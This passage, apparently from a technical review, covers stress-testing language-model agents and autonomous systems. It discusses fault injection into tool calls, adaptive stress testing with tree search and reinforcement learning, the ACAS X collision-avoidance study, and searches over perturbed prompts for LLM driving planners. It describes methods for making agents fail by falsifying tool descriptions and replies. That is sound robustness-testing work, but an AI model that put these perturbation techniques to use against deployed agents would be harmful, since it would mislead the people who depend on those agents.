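Small changes can lower success more than large ones. With Hunyuan-3-High, falsifying a tool's description lowered success by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5. These are losses of four tasks and one task out of 19, so the comparison is weak. A plausible reason for the difference is that a missing tool is obvious, whereas a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

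Xu and colleagues also read all 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a disturbed task after passing the undisturbed version. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and it did not suggest in any of the 30 that its input had been altered. Some of the failures could be due to chance, because each task was run only once with the disturbance and once without.

### Whether more capable models cope better

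Iannillo and colleagues used their fault profile to test agents that call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface for this. They gave 25 tasks to two open models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks (the software that passes messages between the model and the tools). They ran each combination three times under each of the three conditions described above, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model graded the answers.

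With faults injected, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, so most of the drop came from worse answers rather than from crashes or timeouts.

The larger model did not keep a larger share of its clean score than the smaller one, but the confidence interval is wide enough to include a modest advantage for either. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 against 3.9), so the two did not face quite the same test. The study, which compared two models from the same family, therefore gives no evidence that scale helps, but it doesn't rule that out.

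In Xu and colleagues' wider comparison, more capable models tended to lose less of their clean score, but with ten models the trend was not statistically significant, and it had large exceptions. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, yet on APEX-Agents one lost 4% of its clean score and the other lost 47%. Capability is at best a rough guide to these losses, so a tester should measure the agent they plan to use.

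The framework may matter as well. In the MCP study, agents in the LangChain framework lost the least. Agents in another framework encountered almost four times as many faults per run (8.6 against 2.3), mainly because they made more tool calls. Agents tested at the same fault rate per call can encounter different numbers of faults, so the tester should report the number for each agent.

### Breaking what a successful run relied on

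A fixed list can include many faults that don't matter to a particular task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) derived their disturbances from successful runs instead. They tested agents that type commands into a terminal and read the output. A language model examined a successful run and listed the conditions in the environment that the run depended on, such as a certain folder being writable. Their program then broke one of these conditions, for example by making the folder read-only, and left the instructions and the checker unchanged.

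A changed task qualified only if the original reference solution failed, an adapted one succeeded, and a capable model solved it at least once. On 87 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a public benchmark, the average success rate of seven models fell from 56.2% to 39.8%. On 140 tasks from an easier set, it fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents what had changed, but not how to respond, recovered a substantial part of the loss. The agents had often found signs of the change on their own, but failed to work out the cause or kept trying the same approach.

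The selection keeps only changes that break the original solution, so these losses don't measure how often agents fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, one of the seven models compared, has an advantage because each changed task had to be one that it could solve.

### Actions that take effect without a reply

To find failure B, an injector must let the action happen and then lose the reply. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tested such faults by crashing an agent's runtime, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, at chosen moments. It replayed 96 recorded model responses instead of calling a model, so the results concern the runtime and not the model's judgement.

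In 200 cases where a crash followed the action or the same request arrived twice, each of three simple runtimes repeated the action 117 times. A fuller runtime never repeated it, because it gives every action a fixed identifier and the target system refuses a second action with the same identifier. With this protection, the shop in failure B would not pay the second $200.

But the agent could still tell the customer that the refund had failed. The study also tested the full runtime without its check of the target system after a crash. This version repeated no actions, but in all 100 crashes that came after the action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A tester who counts only double payments would give it a perfect score. The full runtime's protections also slow it down, to about a seventh as many operations per second as the simplest runtime.

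The 200 cases are less evidence than they seem, because all the trials reuse 24 constructed tasks. The preprint has not been peer reviewed.

### Why more disturbance is not always worse

Testing an agent only at the heaviest level of disturbance may not show how well it will do at lighter ones. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) found that agents didn't always do better when the disturbance was lighter. Their agents play a game on a grid, where they must collect three keys and leave through a door while seeing only the cells around them. The researchers varied one disturbance at a time with the others switched off.

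GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game moved it to a fixed landmark every 10 steps, but it did worse with some longer intervals. Moderate noise in their observations improved the results of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 mini did badly when a few cells were hidden but much better when the most cells were hidden.

One plausible explanation is that moving an agent can free it from a dead end or show it a new part of the grid. Another is that heavy uncertainty can prompt an agent to check its surroundings when mild uncertainty doesn't. As the share of hidden cells grew, GPT-5 mini went from never using the action that reveals them to using it 2.6 times per game.

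However, each point in these comparisons is the average of only five games. An agent that wins 60% of its games at every level would show a gap of 40 percentage points or more between two levels about a third of the time. The individual peaks and dips could easily be noise, and the tester would need many more games to know which are real.

The refund agent shows how the effect can arise without noise. The shop loses nothing if the balance call times out and the agent gets no balance, but it loses $50 if the call returns a day-old balance. An injector that replaced stale replies with timeouts would therefore remove more information and cause fewer failures. So a tester should run several levels rather than infer the result at one level from the result at another.

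### When an injected fault is evidence

Before attributing a failure to an injected fault, the tester has to confirm that the fault occurred. In its original trials of lost and delayed replies, *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* had no record proving that the faults had occurred. It counted all 500 of these trials on each operating system as unknown and ran a new set in which the injector logged every fault. In the new trials, each simple runtime repeated the action in 66 of 100 cases, and the full runtime never repeated it.

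A fault also tests an agent only if the agent encounters it. In the MCP study, 55 of the 450 runs in the fault condition (12.2%) never encountered one, in 17 cases because the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. One agent converted units from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. When Iannillo and colleagues excluded these 55 runs, the drop in the average score was 67% instead of 60%. The 60% figure describes what happens when the tools are faulty, including the agent's tendency to avoid them, while the 67% figure describes what happens when an agent encounters a fault. However, the runs behind the 67% figure are not a random sample, because the agent's own choices affected whether it encountered a fault.

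A test also has to show that the fault caused the outcome. *SSCBench* examines this in 1,191 faulted runs with five models. It injects a fault only if the model has already solved the task without one. It then records when the agent first relies on the false information, and whether and when the agent sees evidence that contradicts it.

In one of its faults, an airline tool confirms a change to a reservation without making the change. An agent can detect this by reading the reservation again. The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, but in most of those 101 it had not yet seen any contrary evidence. It had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in 17, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

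The models also failed for different reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro never reread the reservation and relied on the false confirmation every time. GPT-5.6 Luna always reread the reservation first and was misled only once in 29 runs. A smaller DeepSeek model usually reread it first, but in at least 13 runs it relied on the confirmation anyway. An instruction to reread the reservation might fix DeepSeek-V4-Pro's problem but would do little for the smaller model.

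The environment also affects whether the agent relies on the false confirmation. When the testers removed a cue to reread the reservation, the agent relied on it in all 115 runs, up from 76. For failure A, the tester should therefore record whether the agent saw that the credit was missing before it paid.

### What lists and random draws miss

Injecting single faults from a list can't trigger failure C, which needs three particular stale replies in the same run. The tests by Bai and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues would miss any failure like C because they apply one disturbance at a time. Both papers leave combinations to future work.

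The tester could extend the list to every combination of up to three faults, which takes only 130 faulted runs for the refund agent. But with 20 calls and 12 kinds of fault, there are almost 2 million combinations of exactly three faults, and each needs several runs.

Random draws at the refund agent's fault rates produce C only about once in a million runs. Higher fault rates help, but C is still rare. *ReliabilityBench*'s medium setting makes 2.6% of replies stale, and at that rate C would turn up about once in 55,000 runs. A batch of 1,280 runs, the size of the whole benchmark experiment, would have about a 2% chance of including it. If the tester injected faults into 20% of calls, split evenly among 12 kinds, each kind would affect one call in 60, and C would turn up about once in 216,000 runs.

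Random draws also don't use earlier results. About one run in 10,000 has both a stale balance and a stale limit, which is one fault short of C. After such a run, the next draw is no more likely to include the stale confirmation than before.

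## Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) searches for the most probable runs that end in failure. A search algorithm chooses disturbances in a simulator, receives a score for each run, and uses the scores to decide which disturbances to try next. Lee and colleagues developed AST for aircraft, and researchers have since used it to test self-driving cars and planners built on language models.

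### The objective and the reward

AST looks for the sequence of disturbances that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{t_{\text{end}}-1}} \; \prod_{t=0}^{t_{\text{end}}-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{t_{\text{end}}} \in E$$

Here $E$ is the set of states that the tester counts as failures. The formula expresses the "most likely failure" of the refund example step by step.

An algorithm finds out whether it has met the condition only when the run ends. Lee and colleagues therefore turn the problem into a reward, a number that the algorithm receives at each step and tries to maximise in total:

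$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for reaching a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close a harmless run came to failure, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft.

Reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, add up the rewards of a run, but the probability of a run is a product. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum. It also keeps sequences in the same order of probability, since a more probable sequence always has a larger logarithm.

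The refund agent's failure A has one stale reply and four normal ones, so the sum is log 0.01 + 4 log 0.96, or about −4.8. With a bonus of 100, the total reward for the run (its return) is 95.2. The table gives the returns for all three failures and for a harmless run without disturbances, where $d = 1$.

| Run | Log-probability | Return if $R_E = 100$ | Return if $R_E = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
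| A | −4.8 | 95.2 | −4.8 |
| B | −7.1 | 92.9 | −7.1 |
| C | −13.9 | 86.1 | −13.9 |

With the bonus, A has the highest return, as it should. Without it, the undisturbed run has the highest return, and the search would learn to leave the agent undisturbed. A beats the undisturbed run only if $R_E + d$ is more than 4.6, the difference between their log-probabilities. If C were the only failure, $R_E + d$ would have to be more than 13.7. The tester doesn't know in advance how improbable the failures are, so the bonus should be large. Koren and colleagues instead give failures a reward of 0 and runs without failure a large penalty (100,000 in their pedestrian example). This has the same effect, because only the difference between the two rewards matters.

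The log-probabilities also lead the search to drop disturbances that a failure doesn't need. Suppose the search finds a run in which the balance is stale and the order lookup times out. The shop overpays, and the return is 91.8. The same run without the timeout scores 95.2, so a search that keeps improving will drop the timeout, leaving the developer with fewer possible causes to check.

The same term, which rewards likely disturbances, can lead a search away from failure before it has found one. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that this can happen with a mature system, which fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances. Suppose the developer has fixed A, which leaves B as the most likely failure. With $d = 1$, a run in which only the refund call times out has a return of −4.7, compared with −1.2 for the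 undisturbed run, so the search learns to avoid the timeout that B requires.

A miss distance corrects this if it falls by more than 3.5 when the refund call times out, because the timeout lowers the log-probability by that much. If $d$ is 10 for an undisturbed run and 5 for a run with an unconfirmed payment, the returns are −10.2 and −8.7, and the search moves towards B.

### Tree search on random seeds

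Lee and colleagues tested a compiled collision-avoidance program whose internal state they could not see. Their search therefore chose only a random seed at each step, and the simulator used that seed to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. Seeds make the draws repeatable, so a list of them fully describes a run.

Their algorithm is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It builds a tree whose root is the start of the run. Each branch is a seed for the next step, and each node is a sequence of seeds the algorithm has already tried.

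Every simulated run begins at the root and moves down the tree by selection. At a node $s$, the algorithm takes the seed $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}$$

$Q(s,x)$ is the average return of earlier runs that used seed $x$ at node $s$, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the algorithm has tried the seed there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried seeds. The constant $c$ sets its size, and Lee and colleagues used 100.

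There are far too many seeds to try them all, and if the algorithm drew a new one at every visit, it would never return to a promising one. A widening rule therefore allows a new seed only when the number already tried at the node is below $kN(s)^{\alpha}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to that node. With the study's settings ($k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$), 2,000 runs produce about 320 different seeds at the first step, so the algorithm tries each about six times on average.

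When the run reaches a sequence that isn't in the tree, the algorithm adds it as a new node, then finishes the run with random seeds, a step called the rollout. Random seeds produce disturbances at their usual rates, so a rollout is a random test that starts partway through a run.

After the run, the algorithm updates the averages along the path it took through the tree. If $q$ is the total reward from a given step to the end, and $N(s,x)$ now includes this run, the update is

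$$Q(s,x) \leftarrow Q(s,x) + \frac{q - Q(s,x)}{N(s,x)}$$

Suppose the search has finished three runs of the refund agent and is about to choose a seed for the first call of the fourth. It has tried one seed twice, with one harmless run and one that hit failure A, for an average return of 47. It has tried a second seed once, without a failure. The widening rule doesn't allow a third seed yet. The first seed scores 47 plus a bonus of 83, or 130, and the second scores −1.2 plus a bonus of 118, or about 117, so the algorithm takes the first seed again.

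This example also shows a weakness of the averages. The first seed's high score is luck, because the first call had nothing to do with failure A, and the search needs more runs to correct it. Once the tree is deeper, the stale balance at the second call gets a high score, because runs that share it keep failing.

To return to a node, the simulator restarts and replays the seeds that led there. The algorithm also records the best run so far separately from the tree, because that run often comes from a rollout, whose individual steps the tree doesn't store. At the end, the tester gets the seeds of that run and can use them to replay the failure.

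### What the simulator must provide

The search needs only the reset, step and end-of-run functions described earlier, though it can also use a miss distance if the tester has one. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state.

The seeds have to determine everything random. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) requires the search to control all the randomness in the simulation and the system under test to respond deterministically. Otherwise, replaying the same seeds could lead to a different state, and the averages in the tree would mix results from different situations. A language model that samples its output does not meet the second requirement.

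Searching over seeds is wasteful if the tester can set faults directly. About 307 of the 320 seeds at the refund agent's first call would produce a normal reply, and the algorithm would treat them as 307 different choices. With direct control, each call needs only three branches: normal, timeout and stale. Seeds make more sense for continuous disturbances, such as a pilot's turn rate, where almost every draw is different.

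### The collision-avoidance study

ACAS X, the system that Lee and colleagues tested, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the simulated pilots turned, climbed and changed speed. They always obeyed the system's instructions, after a delay of five seconds for the first instruction and three seconds for later ones.

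For two aircraft, the search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions, which were drawn from a statistical model based on US radar data. It found a near collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. For three aircraft, which started on a circle and flew towards its centre, it ran 1,000 simulations per encounter and found a near collision in 25 of 100.

These percentages are not failure rates, because the starting positions were likely to lead to a near collision and the search then picked the pilots' worst-timed manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues judged many of the resulting encounters extremely rare in operation. The search also does not prove that the other 82 two-aircraft encounters are safe.

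To test whether the search was worth its extra computation, tree search and direct random sampling were each given the same computing time on a laptop. Random sampling found no near collisions in any of 100 encounters at any running time tested, while tree search found more near collisions as the running time increased.

One typical failure came from the pilots' delay in responding. The system issued an instruction for one aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before its pilot responded. The aircraft was therefore below the other one when it began to climb. The system reversed the instruction, but the pilot's second delay left too little time.

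The three-aircraft search also found a design flaw that the developers already knew about and were working on. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they pass above and below it. In the runs that the search found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. The system gave them all the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. This is good evidence for the method, because the search had no information about how the coordination worked and still found a flaw that the experts considered important.

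### Comparing two versions

Developers who update an agent often want to know what the update broke. Searching only the new version may keep returning a failure that the old version also has. Differential adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely failure that occurs in one version but not the other.

Lee and colleagues run two simulators side by side, one with each version, and feed both the same seeds. As long as the versions behave alike, they meet the same disturbances. The rewards for the second version have the opposite sign:

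$$G = \underbrace{\big(R_E \text{ or } -d^{(1)}\big)}_{\text{new version}} \; - \; \underbrace{\big(R_E \text{ or } -d^{(2)}\big)}_{\text{old version}} \; + \; \sum_t \big(\log p^{(1)}_t + \log p^{(2)}_t\big)$$

In each bracket, $R_E$ applies if that version fails and $-d$ if it doesn't. The return is highest when the new version fails on a likely path and the old version stays far from failure.

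Suppose an update to the refund agent introduces an error that makes it pay without checking the balance or the limit if both calls time out. An ordinary search on the new version would still find A, since one stale reply is more likely than two timeouts. In the differential search, both versions fail on A, so the bonuses cancel and A's return is −9.5. The two timeouts have a return of 100 + 1 − 14.3 = 86.7, so the search finds them instead.

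Lee and colleagues compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was to replace. They searched 2,700 encounters for near collisions that happened only with ACAS X, and 2,700 for those that happened only with TCAS, keeping the ten best paths from each encounter. They found 28 near-collision paths for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. They were reassured that this agreed with earlier studies, in which ACAS X was safer.

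The path counts are weak evidence for this, because up to ten paths come from the same encounter. Even if all 67 paths were independent, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The number of encounters that led to a near collision is a better comparison, with 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Chance would produce that split about one time in 20. Direct simulation is more convincing. In the largest data set that Lee and colleagues cite, with 75 million encounters, ACAS X lowered the probability of a near collision by 17%.

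The individual failures are more useful than the counts, which would not have shown the developers the trade-off in ACAS X. It waits longer before it alerts, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes reversed its instructions just before or after two aircraft crossed in altitude, and so brought them back together.

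### Other ways to search

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to output the disturbances, can also maximise the reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) compared it with tree search in three simulated scenarios where a car approaches a crosswalk with one or two pedestrians. In all three, the network found a collision that was more probable than the one tree search found, and they report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps.

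The paper's own figures support this for only two of the scenarios. In the other, the network used 800,000 steps, 43% of the 1.85 million counted for tree search. The tree search totals are the average number of steps in one search multiplied by 100, to represent what a tester would need for confidence in the result. One search in that scenario took about 18,500 steps on average, far fewer than the network. The network's advantage therefore depends on how hard the failure is to reach and how many times the tester repeats the tree search.

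In the same comparison, a single seed set both the pedestrians' movements and the noise in the car's sensors. Tree search could not keep a useful movement without the unnecessary noise that came with it, which made its collisions look less probable than they needed to be. The same would happen if one seed controlled both whether a tool call is late and whether its reply is stale, so it is better to give each disturbance its own control.

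The choice of algorithm matters most when there is no miss distance. Koren and Kochenderfer compared deep reinforcement learning, tree search and Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for games with rare rewards. Go-Explore stores the situations it has reached, picks one, replays the disturbances that led there and explores from that point. It is more likely to pick situations that look valuable or that it has rarely visited.

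| Crosswalk scenario | Deep reinforcement learning | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss distance available, 50 steps | Found failures | Found failures | Found failures |
| No miss distance, 50 steps | None | Found failures | Found failures |
| No miss distance, 100 steps | None | None | Found failures |

Each algorithm had 100 rounds of 500 runs or steps, so a longer search might have changed some of these results. In the 50-step scenario without a miss distance, tree search found likelier failures than Go-Explore did, so Go-Explore is worth using mainly for long runs.

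The first scenario also shows that a search can stop far from the best answer, so a tester who reports "the most likely failure" usually means the most likely one the search found. The researchers designed the scenario so that the most ordinary behavior leads to a collision, which makes the highest possible return 0. None of the three algorithms came close to 0 on its own. The researchers then applied the backwards algorithm to each failure. It trains a network from the last step of the failing run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start, looking for a more probable way to fail. This improved every result and brought tree search and deep reinforcement learning almost to 0.

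Each of these searches begins from a single starting situation, so a tester who wants to cover many order sizes or customer histories would have to repeat the search for each one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) avoid this by giving the network the starting situation as an input and choosing a new one at random for each training run. One network can then search for failures across the whole range.

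### What the answer depends on

The objective assumes that disturbances are independent over time, given the current state, but the tester can model lasting outages by including the outage in the state. In the earlier example of a payment-server outage that always lasts through call 5, the simulator would record at call 4 that the server is down. The second timeout is then certain, which raises the return for B from 92.9 to 96.4, so the search selects B instead of A.

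The search also relies on the disturbance model being correct. In the refund example, A is the most likely failure because the model puts the share of stale replies at 1%. If the true share were below about one in 1,100, B would be more likely. Stale replies are hard to find in logs, so a tester could easily be wrong by this much. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search with a few plausible values for the most doubtful probabilities. If the same failure comes back each time, the ranking doesn't depend on which of those values is right. Koren and colleagues list the need for accurate models as a limitation of the method, along with the risk that the search settles on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

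For some disturbances, nobody can write a credible probability model. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) tested a driving program on a simulated highway. The search controlled the eight nearest cars, each of which could brake, accelerate, change lanes to the left or right, or do nothing. That gives 390,625 combinations of actions at every step, and what one driver does depends on the others.

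Researchers dropped the log-probability from the reward and instead rewarded the search for reaching states that people would call dangerous. They identified these states with a classifier trained on examples that people had labeled. In one of two test situations, the median share of a failing run that broke a formal set of driving rules was 32%, up from 21% with a simpler reward based on the distance to the car ahead. This helps a tester who wants to see bad driving, but the search no longer looks for the most likely failure.

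### Finding more than one failure

AST returns one best path, and if the tester asks for several, they tend to be variations of it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) asked for 25 failures in a scenario with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped, which no driving program could have prevented.

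They then replaced the constant reward for a failure with one that increased the more the paths of the cars and pedestrians differed, on average, from those in the best failures already found. With the same number of iterations, pedestrians still caused 15 of the 25 failures, but in 4 a car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and in 6 the second car followed the first too closely. For a tool-using agent, the tester would need a different measure of distance, such as how many calls have a different fault. The choice of measure determines which kind of variety the search looks for.

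A simpler approach is to remove each failure from $E$ once it is found, then search again. On the refund agent, the second search would return B. But the tester has to define the removed failure narrowly. C also involves a stale balance, so removing every run with one would hide C.

A more ambitious aim is to sample from all failures in proportion to how often they would occur:

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbb{1}[f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi] \; p(\mathbf{x})$$

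The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for failing runs and 0 otherwise. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) search for failures with a sampler that follows gradients, which show how a small change in each disturbance affects the probability of the run and its distance from failure. They run several samplers from different starting points so that the samplers don't all find the same kind of failure. This method found failures more efficiently than the methods they compared it with and covered more of the possible disturbances. But the simulator and the system under test must both be differentiable, so the method can't be used on an agent that runs on a company's hosted model.

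*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that needs only the ability to run the simulator. It trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce disturbances. The method starts with ordinary random runs and trains the model to produce disturbances that bring a run to a chosen distance from failure. It then uses the model to generate disturbances meant to bring runs closer to failure, simulates them, adds the results to the training data and repeats. The method covered more kinds of failure with fewer runs than existing methods that treat the simulator as a black box. On a simulated lunar lander test problem, random sampling took 2 billion runs and 520 days of computing time, while this method was limited to 100,000 runs. The disturbances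 are all continuous numbers, such as sensor noise, so the method would need changes to choose between a timeout and a stale reply.

Even perfect sampling would provide little information about rare but expensive failures. For the refund agent, 92% of failing runs would include A and 8% would include B, but only about one in 11,000 would include C. A tester worried about large losses can narrow $E$ to losses above $1,000. C is then the most likely failure, and with a bonus of 100 its return of 86.1 is the highest possible. The search still has to find three particular stale replies. Each lowers the log-probability by 4.6, so the miss distance has to fall by more than 4.6 with each one.

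## Adapting the search to language-model agents

Lee and colleagues designed AST for a fast simulator and a program that always responds in the same way to the same input. An agent built on a language model is slower and more expensive to run, and its output varies. The disturbances used to test it are mostly text, and a run that ends without failure rarely shows how close the agent came to failing.

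### What has to change

An aircraft search varies numbers, such as a pilot's turn rate. For an agent, there are more ways to rewrite a single tool reply than any search could try, and most of them would be gibberish or make no difference. Testers therefore usually give the search a list of discrete options, such as a normal, timed-out or stale reply to each of the refund agent's calls. They can assign each option a probability and check that the task stays solvable, but the search can't find failures that require a disturbance missing from the list. Some testers have a language model write the disturbances instead, which widens the search, but nobody knows how likely the text is to occur in ordinary use.

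Because the agent samples its output, the search has to try each disturbance several times and score it by the average. It can cache these results and reuse them when it returns to the same disturbance. This saves money and makes the results repeatable, which tree search requires.

The missing distance to failure is harder to replace. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which applies AST to aircraft software, uses a miss distance to guide the search. No such number exists for an agent that gives a customer a wrong answer. A tester can instead use the share of repeated runs that fail, the number of checkpoints missed or a grade from a language model that reads the run. The grade is the most flexible, but a search that maximises it will also favour runs that the model wrongly grades as failures. A program or a person should therefore confirm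 the failures it finds.

Agents sometimes do better under a heavier disturbance, as they did in the grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used. A search that always increases the disturbance could therefore move away from a failure.

### Driving with missing sensor data

*Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (Chakraborty, Pohovey et al., 2026) applied AST's tree search to small open language models that drive a simulated car on a highway. A program turns the sensor data into text that gives the position, speed, acceleration and lane of the car and its nearest neighbors. The model reads this text and picks one of five actions: merge left, merge right, accelerate, decelerate or carry on as before.

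They first changed the prompts by hand. Shuffling the order of the details strongly affected the models' decisions, even though it removed no information.

The search freezes the simulation at one moment and changes only the prompt. It has nine actions. Two set the driving style to conservative or aggressive, four each remove one type of sensor reading, and the other three remove the worked examples from the prompt, add noise to the readings and shuffle the details. The search must choose one style and keep at least one type of reading. There are 15 possible combinations of reading types, and the style, examples, noise and order each have two settings, so there are 15 × 2⁴ = 240 possible prompts, which the study calls perturbation states.

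At each new state, the program samples five decisions from the model and scores them with one of three measures. If $C_a$ of the five decisions choose action $a$, the first two are

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_a \frac{C_a}{5}\log\frac{C_a}{5}, \qquad D = \frac{1}{0.8^5}\prod_a \left(1-\frac{C_a}{5}\right)$$

$H$ is entropy and $D$ is what the study calls action diversity. Both are 0 when all five decisions agree and 1 when all five differ. If four decisions are to decelerate and one is to carry on, $H$ is 0.31 and $D$ is 0.48. The third measure, $L$, is the negative of the average reward that the five decisions earn in the simulator, which rewards speed and penalises collisions.

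$H$ and $D$ can be computed from the model's output alone, but they measure disagreement, not danger. In one scenario, Chakraborty and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 (a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta) the aggressive style and noisy readings without position, acceleration or lane. All five decisions were to accelerate, so $D$ was 0, even though the model had no information about where the other cars were.

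The same scenario shows why a search shouldn't accept only improvements. With the conservative style and no worked examples, Llama's decisions varied widely ($D$ = 0.87). Shuffling the details made all five decisions agree, and then removing the lane data raised $D$ to 0.94. A search that accepted only improvements would reject the shuffle. However, these changes in $D$ are among the largest in the tree, so chance probably contributed to them.

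### A reward without probabilities

The search receives a reward for each action equal to the change in the chosen measure $U$, which is $H$, $D$ or $L$:

$$r_k = U(s_{k+1}) - U(s_k), \qquad \sum_k r_k = U(s_{\text{last}})$$

The rewards along a path add up to the value of $U$ at its end, since $U$ starts at 0. They don't depend on how likely the sensors are to fail, so a prompt with three missing readings is penalized no more than a prompt with one. The search therefore finds damaging disturbances regardless of how likely they are. Chakraborty and colleagues describe adaptive stress testing (AST) as a framework for finding worst-case conditions, whereas Lee and colleagues define it as a method for finding the most likely path to a failure. Because the term is used in both senses, a reader of a report on a language model can tell which one applies only by checking what the reward measures.

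On the refund agent, a search with this kind of reward and $U$ equal to the money lost would converge on failure C. The reward is $50 for the first stale reply, nothing for the second and $4,950 for the third, for a total of $5,000. Chakraborty and colleagues note that a tester could change the reward to penalise unlikely sensor failures. For the refund agent, a penalty alone wouldn't lead the search to the most likely failure. Adding the log-probability to the loss gives C a score of 4,986 and A a score of 45, so the search would still favour C. The tester also has to give every failure the same bonus, as AST does.

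### What the driving searches found

For each model, Chakraborty and colleagues chose 20 moments from recorded drives so that the moments' descriptions differed as much as possible, and built a search tree for each moment. A full search ran for 1,000 iterations and visited nearly all 240 states. Two searches that used less compute visited about 60. For searches that used $H$, the table gives the average share of visited states in which the five decisions included at least three different actions.

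| Search | Iterations | Longest path | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Dolphin 3.0 (8B) | Qwen 3.0 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000 | 7 actions | 61% | 53% | 24% |
| Deep | 64 | 7 actions | 64% | 54% | 18% |
| Shallow | 100 | 5 actions | 61% | 51% | 27% |

The searches that visited only 60 of the 240 states produced similar profiles to the full searches, and the researchers conclude that a partial tree is an efficient way to search. The table supports a weaker claim, that a quarter of the states is enough to estimate how often a model becomes inconsistent, and a random quarter would be enough too. If the search were good at finding states where the model is inconsistent, those states would make up a larger share of the 60 it visited than of all 240. In half of these results their share is no larger, and in the other half it is larger by at most 3 percentage points.

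A comparison with random search can show whether the tree is worth building. Chakraborty and colleagues set up two random baselines for Qwen. One picks states at random without repeats, and the other builds a tree but chooses every action at random. The tree search runs until it has visited about 120 different states in each scenario, and the more efficient method finds more undesirable states for the same number visited. If "undesirable" means at least three different actions, 24% of all Qwen's states qualify. Random picking should therefore find about 29 in 120, and tree search has to find clearly more than that.

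With only five samples per state, the search can also mistake chance results for real failures. Suppose a model makes an unsafe choice 10% of the time whatever the prompt says. Among 240 states, about two would show at least three unsafe choices out of five by chance, and the search would return them as its best results. Caching makes this worse because the program never samples those states again. The tester should therefore draw new samples for the top results before reporting them. In 20 new samples, such a state would show about two unsafe choices, in line with the 10% rate.

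The prompts carried over to new situations to some extent. Given a new moment on the road, the program looked up the most similar of its 20 scenarios and applied the prompt settings that had caused the most or the least disagreement there. This clearly changed how consistent Qwen was, but it had less effect on Llama and Dolphin, which were often inconsistent anyway. Deliberately making Qwen crash was harder, and Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that 20 scenarios were too few. Some prompts that the search had rated desirable under $L$ led to crashes, because the simulator's one-step reward favors speed and the collision came later.

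They also report preliminary work on two other tasks with Qwen. In crowd navigation, a robot has to cross an arena among 20 simulated people, and the search can leave people out of the description or hide their position, velocity or size. The robot's action is a velocity, so the researchers replaced the count of different actions with the average distance between the sampled velocities. Many disturbances led the robot away from its goal, towards people or over the speed limit. In lunar landing, where random gusts of wind push the craft, the search used $L$. In the one scenario they describe, removing the position data consistently led to poor rewards.

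We can learn little about the model from some of these failures. Nobody could reliably land a craft without knowing where it is, and the model can't decline to try, because it has to choose an engine setting at every step. The disturbed task may therefore not be solvable in the sense used earlier. The result still helps a developer decide which sensor needs a backup.

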